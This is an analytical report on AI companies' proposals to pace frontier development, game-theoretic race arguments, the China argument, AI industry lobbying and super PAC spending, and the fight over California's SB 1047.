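Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. It adds that this lets outsiders check on Anthropic but does not slow anything down. The second step would need the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei compared part of the third step to the SALT treaties, which limited Soviet and American nuclear missiles, and called that part just barely possible.

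Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. This broke no promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but it shows how little he had promised. Karpf (2026) similarly complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that on the day the essay appeared, Altman promised evaluators the same access. By December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were doing something useful but had not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

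Both companies published new proposals on 30 November. Anthropic said the training delay mentioned in its prospectus would last at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had also begun waiting 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it asked Congress to require everyone to wait longer.

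OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

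OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that OpenAI had published its own progress on this measure even though the figures were commercially sensitive.

### Whether a conditional offer costs anything

An offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to little when the others are unlikely to agree. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, called Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept". The companies reply that slowing down alone would only put someone else ahead. The race model is useful for testing both arguments.

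If the two teams with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 agree on complete safety, the leader's expected value rises from 0.6 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.5. Both gain, so both can sincerely want the deal. But the runner-up could then secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7, overtake the leader, and expect almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. A company's offer to slow down if its rivals do is therefore worth little unless someone can detect cheating. Admitting evaluators and publishing sensitive figures make cheating easier to detect, so they are better evidence in a company's favour than the offer itself.

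Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a leader that publicly commits to complete safety and keeps its word, but the outcome can be worked out from their model's rules. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the ordinary race has a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader refuses to race, the runner-up can win with a safety level of just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. In this case a lone pause lowers the risk as well as changing who leads, because the new leader no longer has to abandon most of its caution to get ahead. A leader that cared only about avoiding a disaster would step aside, so the old leader would refuse only because it wants to win.

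A third team can reverse the result. If the two teams behind the leader are equally capable and just as hostile to each other, then once the leader steps aside they will race until neither takes any safety precautions, and disaster becomes certain. The companies' reply is therefore strongest when several rivals are close together. American developers seem to be in that situation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei described them as rarely more than a few months apart.

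But companies have slowed down alone, which contradicts the stronger claim that they cannot do so at all. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for part of September. Both companies stayed competitive, and Anthropic had the best model on the market again by October. A developer can evidently delay for weeks, and sometimes months, without falling out of contention. It is much less certain that one could delay for a year, and none has tried.

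Outsiders also cannot easily check these delays. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The delay probably happened, since a false statement in the prospectus would be illegal. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

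Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a leading company can improve its rivals by example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this description. However, Amodei concedes that leading by example works best for whoever is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The belief that a leader can improve its rivals can therefore justify both more caution and more speed, and a company that profits from speed has a reason to find the argument for speed more persuasive.

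### Whether rules would hand the lead to China

People make the same argument about countries, saying that if the United States restrains its developers, China will overtake it and the most powerful AI will belong to an authoritarian state. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, makes the case by asking readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the breakthrough of late 2022. Companies have also made the argument to officials. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

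In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests the argument by asking whether giving up safety rules would make a country more secure. Abiri identifies three things that would have to be true for the argument to hold.

The argument for removing the rules works only if doing so would produce a lasting lead. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence against a permanent lead in ordinary products, but it is weaker if AI begins to build its successors, because a lead of a few months might then grow before anyone could catch up. Rapid catching up is also a reason not to slow down, since a country with a short lead can quickly lose it.

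The rules would also have to slow innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites research that generally found environmental regulation had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is reasonable for testing or reporting requirements, but not for a slowdown, whose purpose is to delay more capable models.

Finally, the added speed would have to help national security more than the lost protection harms it. Abiri thinks it would not, because unregulated models would give adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually produce systems no country can control. This is the strongest of the three replies, because the United States does not benefit from building an AI system first if its developers lose control of it.

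Abiri also claims that the China argument persists because it serves companies that want to avoid oversight. Companies do have that interest, but many officials and researchers with no stake in AI companies share the fear of China, and the argument could be correct even though it helps companies.

The larger the American lead, the more cautious the country could be without an agreement. In *America First*, mtslive argues that the United States could slow down alone because it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. thezvi also believes the lead is larger than Amodei's estimate of rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Amodei accepts that even this lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect it.

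Even on Amodei's figures, the China argument does not rule out a six-week delay or a three-month wait before a new model helps to build the next. The extra year or two he hoped for in September is longer than the lead over China, so it would require either China's agreement or a way to hold it back. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September, however, when Trump hosted Xi in Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

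## Lobbying and election spending, and what they can be shown to change

The cost of delay gives AI companies a reason to resist binding rules. Some of their political activity is public because US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter and political committees to report what they raise and spend. These records show that the companies have a way to reach lawmakers, but not that this changed any lawmaker's decision.

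### What a lobbying filing records and omits

A company that employs lobbyists reports each quarter an estimate of what it spent on lobbying, the names of its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they raised, and the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted. It does not have to name the officials they met or break down its spending by subject.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company reporting its lobbying does not have to reveal whether it was for or against a bill, and that a declared expense is no evidence that the lobbying worked. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the controls tightened, while Nvidia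 sells the chips they restrict. Adding the two companies' spending together would probably combine money from opposite sides.

Lobbying filings leave out a good deal of paid influence. People must register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a former official who mostly gives strategic advice may not have to. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that TurbineOne, a military AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with its messaging, but that Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it and nobody has to disclose the fees. Advertising, research grants and political donations don't count as lobbying either.

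### How much the companies spend

Federal lobbying by four companies, in millions of dollars, has grown as follows:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | At most about 3.2 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.64 | Up to 6.0 | Under 2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.4 | About 26.3 | – | 5.99 | 5.9 |

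The recent figures are the most reliable. WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* gives figures for OpenAI and Anthropic for the first quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) covers the second quarter and Anthropic's total for 2025. Infobae provides the third-quarter figures except Meta's, which comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. OpenAI's 2025 figure is an upper limit, based on the company spending roughly $1.2 million in the first half of that year and never more than $1 million in a quarter.

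Most of the earlier figures come from PowerMap (2026) and should be treated with some caution. The company figures in its 2024 table add up to $69.1 million, but it gives the total as $61.5 million. It also lists $26.3 million for Meta in 2024, while OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles the filings, recorded $24.4 million for that year. The higher number is probably Meta's 2025 figure.

Meta still spends more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic together, but its lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic's spending has grown fastest, though from a tiny base. It spent 20 times as much in the first three quarters of 2026 as in all of 2023.

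The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, although the three figures in the table add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The tax definition also covers some state lobbying and appeals to the public, which makes the companies hard to compare, but the difference in definitions doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the three figures.

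POGO more likely added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies. Each company's own total must already include those fees, so this would count them twice. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. The gap was about $1.7 million in both the second and third quarters, as it would be if the companies paid the same firms a regular fee. POGO also lists $6.04 million for Nvidia for the first three quarters, but the company's own filings cannot total more than about $5.4 million if the third quarter was its first above $2 million. Double counting may also explain the Financial Times figure of $380,000 for OpenAI in 2023, which PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites.

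All these sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue. Meta's ratio was similar a year earlier, when it spent $5.8 million (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and had revenue of $51 billion (Computer Weekly, *Trump administration’s One Big Beautiful Bill Act promises to fill Meta’s coffers*).

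The companies may expect a lot from lobbying even though they spend so little on it. If a month's delay to a release costs Anthropic about $2 billion in revenue, a quarter's lobbying would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such a delay by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point, an effect far too small to detect.

The four companies account for only part of the lobbying on AI. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The figure is rough because it can include a client's whole fee even if AI was one of several subjects, and the search terms included robotics and the "internet of things". It also leaves out lobbyists whom companies employ directly. Not all the money came from technology companies. ASCAP, which represents songwriters and music publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

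In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations or their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has throttled federal regulation. Their count can't show that, because it includes anyone who reported lobbying on one of these subjects at least once in the year, whatever they asked for.

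The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in the European Union, up from €113 million in 2023. Their estimate relies on the industry's own declarations and covers everything from privacy to competition law, so it is not comparable with the American figure for AI.

### What the money buys

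Money most reliably buys access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All the members had given money to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only some of the offices, chosen at random. Those offices made senior officials available more than three times as often as the others. The experiment did not measure the effects of the meetings.

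AI executives have had plenty of access to the White House. Several attended a dinner there in September 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a committee that supports President Trump. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money to rebuild the White House ballroom. Access is especially useful when the government makes decisions about one company at a time. Policy analyst Gregory Allen complained that even written AI policy resembles letters to single companies more than rules for everyone, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). But access has limits. Anthropic's record spending did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting its models in June 2026.

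Companies also hire former officials, who know both the subject and the people in charge. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about the subject as before, so clients must have been paying partly for their connection to the senator.

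In AI, the clearest examples of former officials working for industry groups concern data centres. Tanglis and O'Grady report that a former senator and a former congressman lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. A former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents another trade group, to which OpenAI and Anthropic belong. These appointments may affect electricity prices much more than they affect rules on catastrophic risk.

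Expertise is harder to judge because officials need it. Some scholars fear that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited.

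Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil-society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and relied more on law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone provide little support for the theory that industry captures regulators with information. They add that the result is at odds with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

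The study is good evidence about public comments, but a citation count doesn't measure influence. A company that describes how its own unreleased model behaves has nothing to cite, and a regulator may value that description more than ten published articles. Companies can also supply information in private meetings and congressional testimony. Some of the earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while an analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

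Agenda-setting happens early in policymaking, when officials decide which problems deserve attention and which remedies seem reasonable. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named the management of information. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be missing, weak, or too focused on some goals over others. Their answers help identify channels of influence, but 17 opinions can't be used to measure how much influence industry has through each one.

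### The election networks

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The main AI super PACs copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown lost, and The Argument suggests his defeat probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules for cryptocurrency.

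Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules that preempt state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman also gave $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew after a backlash from OpenAI employees. In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Two months later, WKAR put the sum at more than $75 million, so the announced figure probably included pledges.

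Meta set up its own political committees to spend on races in the states, where legislators were passing most of the AI laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, promised "tens of millions" to support friendly candidates across the country. By August 2026, more than $20 million in AI industry money had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Most of this spending does not appear in federal records.

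Public First campaigns for stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, and Amodei has given $1 million of his own. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction may change little, since a donation that covers a group's other costs lets it spend more of its remaining money on candidates.

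The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary on 23 June. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

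Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but it is not clear that its spending caused the loss. Bores' side spent more, and WKAR judged shortly before the vote that the advertising had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. The industry also gained nothing on policy, since the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored Bores' AI law and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. Even if the spending changed who holds the seat, it probably did not change how that person will vote on AI.

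### Why the midterm win rates mislead

In November, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future, a network opposed to strict regulation, won seats in Congress (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). These results are from Bloomberg's count, which NDTV Profit carried while two races remained undecided. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

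A committee can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If it supports 40 certain winners and eight candidates in close races, and all eight lose, it can advertise a win rate of 83% without having changed any result.

Most of the candidates Fairshake supported were clear or likely favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts Fairshake's races by how competitive they were. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. A cryptocurrency newsletter reported a 92% success rate, but about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to support losing candidates.

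Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that the AI networks had devoted only 5% of their direct spending to contested general-election races. The largest exception was the $4.8 million that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

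Public First's results are also hard to interpret. Its committees spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina, and the money may have affected the result. But many of the Democrats it backed benefited from a strong national swing to their party, and several of the Republicans it backed lost in the same swing.

Supporting a winning candidate does not guarantee that candidate's vote. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" on AI. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Donating to a candidate who is sure to win may still be worthwhile, because it can get donors a hearing once the candidate is in office.

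### What voters want

Public opinion is against the industry. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a 2026 NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports another exit poll, in which 56% called AI and data centres at least a major factor in their vote.

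This opposition is mainly about concerns other than catastrophe. Data centres, electricity bills and jobs feature heavily in coverage of the campaign, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters by restricting construction without passing any law on how developers test their models.

Voters often support a measure without caring enough to punish politicians who ignore it, so the gap between public opinion and federal law does not by itself show that money bought the outcome. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually wins when voters take little interest in an issue, and loses much of its advantage when they start to care. AI drew fairly little public attention in 2023 and a great deal by the autumn of 2026, so lobbying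 may have been more effective earlier, even though the companies spent far less on it then.

### Whether the money changes outcomes

Political scientists have found that campaign spending has small effects. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Most people vote for their party, so campaigns can persuade more voters in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same one. Leading the Future seems to have reached a similar view. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought the money would have more effect there on candidates' name recognition and their approach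 to AI.

The best-known study of lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues. They chose 98 issues by asking Washington lobbyists what they had been working on, then followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted, partly because both sides usually had some wealthy allies. Existing policy also reflected earlier contests, so powerful groups had often won before the study began.

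These findings weaken the usual argument that industry influence explains why Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Most proposals for new federal policy fail, so the absence of such a law is roughly what we would expect even if the industry had no special influence. There is also money on both sides. Public First outspent Leading the Future, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that "all the money" favours no regulation at all.

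The same findings suggest that money is more effective when spent opposing a law than supporting one. Supporters need majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who will sign the bill. Opponents need to block it at only one of these points. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates of regulation about the 60 votes. Public First could therefore outspend its rival, help elect several supporters of regulation and still not get a law passed.

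Critics of the industry reply that such studies miss the bills that are never introduced. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide not to introduce a bill, and voting records don't show that decision. White, quoted by WKAR, thought before the New York primary that Bores himself mattered less than the message his race would send to other candidates. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, extends the argument to federal agencies. In a Financial Times report carried by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, she says that companies' lobbying has led the government to give them mild signals instead of enforceable rules.

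This reply is right that the study has a blind spot. Baumgartner and colleagues chose their issues by asking lobbyists, so they could not have included a proposal that died before anyone lobbied on it. But if failed bills and bills that nobody introduces both count as proof of the industry's power, then only a new law could count against the claim.

Events since June 2026 suggest that pro-AI election spending has been a weak deterrent, at least to candidates who already favoured regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said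 it was unlikely to attack another candidate as it had attacked Bores, according to an article published by the advocacy group Encode. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. None of this shows how many less committed politicians stayed quiet.

Researchers can sometimes detect that kind of silence by comparing similar places. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, where several companies made steel, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel alone, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had hardly needed to lobby, because local politicians expected it to object and avoided the subject. A similar study of AI could compare legislators in safe seats with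 those whom a super PAC could plausibly defeat, and count the AI bills each group introduced before and after August 2025.

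## Support for regulation and opposition to particular bills, 2023 to 2025

The largest AI developers wrote many letters to legislators between 2023 and 2025. Unlike lobbying filings, such letters usually show which side a company took. Nearly all of these companies said they supported some kind of regulation, and that general support can be compared with how their letters responded to particular bills.

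### Altman's testimony and the European rules

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that regulating AI was essential. He proposed a new federal agency that would license work on AI above a certain capability level and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Licensing and approval before release are among the costlier remedies for a developer.

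A month later Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the AI Act, a broad law the European Union was still negotiating. Perrigo had obtained documents about the lobbying from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The Act placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left this wording out and gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties.

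OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy that critics often base on this report. The paper's argument also had some merit, since the same model can write birthday greetings and screen job applicants, and only the second use is risky. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony that licences should depend on how capable a model is, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. Eight days after the hearing, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark two days later.

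In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the most general models to codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied for lighter rules. The final Act kept binding duties for these models but left much of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act.

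OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach, so its main objection was not to the rules on catastrophic risk. The Act applies to all these companies whether or not they signed, so their choices are weaker evidence of their views on regulation than they seem.

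By May 2025, Altman had changed his mind about licensing. He told another Senate committee that month that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the *Washington Post*. The AI Now Institute dates the reversal earlier. It notes that OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 1047, which the institute calls a minor safety provision, only fifteen months after Altman called regulation "essential".

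### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), developers had already voluntarily committed to testing their models, but Wiener wanted testing to be a legal duty because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or "what kind of profit pressures those companies will face".

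The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. No publicly known model was that large at the time. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could later change the number of operations, but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

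A developer's duties came in three stages:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent this. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
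3. Afterwards, it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill exempted harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

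If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that barely met the threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages. The bill protected employees who reported dangers, required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

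SB 1047 was much milder than Altman's proposal in that it required no licence. Each developer would decide for itself whether a model was safe enough to release, and the state could challenge that decision in court.

### The letters against the bill

In June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google warned in a letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and more than 130 founders signed a letter saying that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup quotes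 both letters.

The founders also claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was misleading. The version of the bill they were criticising made developers certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement. In a letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more carefully that company officers would have to swear to estimates of uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less informative.

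Andreessen Horowitz's argument about start-ups was weaker. The firm said the $100 million threshold would not protect them because many, including several it had funded, had already raised more than that to train models. This is true, but a company that can spend $100 million on one model can also afford lawyers and testers. The firm also warned that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Under the final text, the developer's duties applied only to those who trained a covered model or spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning one. The commentator thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that almost nothing in the bill applied to anyone else except operators of very large computing clusters.

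The firm also argued that the law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws apply to the attacker, so they give a developer little reason to find out whether its model would help an attacker.

The most serious objection to SB 1047 concerned open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Meta cannot do either for copies of its open Llama models that others have downloaded, and those users can remove the existing safeguards. The bill required developers to consider such changes before a release, a duty that would have been much harder for open developers to meet. If Meta responded by keeping its best models closed, start-ups and university researchers who could not afford to train such models would lose access to them. Supporters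 of the bill could reply that a developer should take more care over a model it cannot recall.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had money at stake in open models, but some other critics of the bill had much less. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, offered to support an early version if Wiener amended it. EFF (2024) liked the bill's plan for a public computing cluster but called the rules for developers "abstract and confusing". In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote that they supported the aim of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face is a company whose business depends on people sharing models.

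Many academics also had commercial interests in AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent of the bill, had recently founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year of the bill's passage, had co-founded the AI company Databricks. The bill therefore had fewer independent critics than a list of names suggests, though these interests do not make the critics' arguments wrong. The bill also had well-known academic supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

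### OpenAI asks for federal rules

OpenAI did not announce its opposition to the bill until 21 August, six days after Wiener had amended it to meet many of the objections. It supported the goal of safe development but argued that questions of national security and competitiveness "require that regulation of frontier models be shaped and implemented at the federal level" (OpenAI, 2024). It also warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts.

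Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He was largely right, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the attorney general's powers only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters. No amendment to the bill's duties could have met this objection, which would have applied to any state law on frontier models.

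Preferring federal rules is reasonable in itself, since federal agencies know more about biological weapons than California does and fifty different state laws would be a nuisance. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also opposed the bill. After the August changes, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" remained. Wiener had already called some of Lofgren's earlier criticisms factually inaccurate in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

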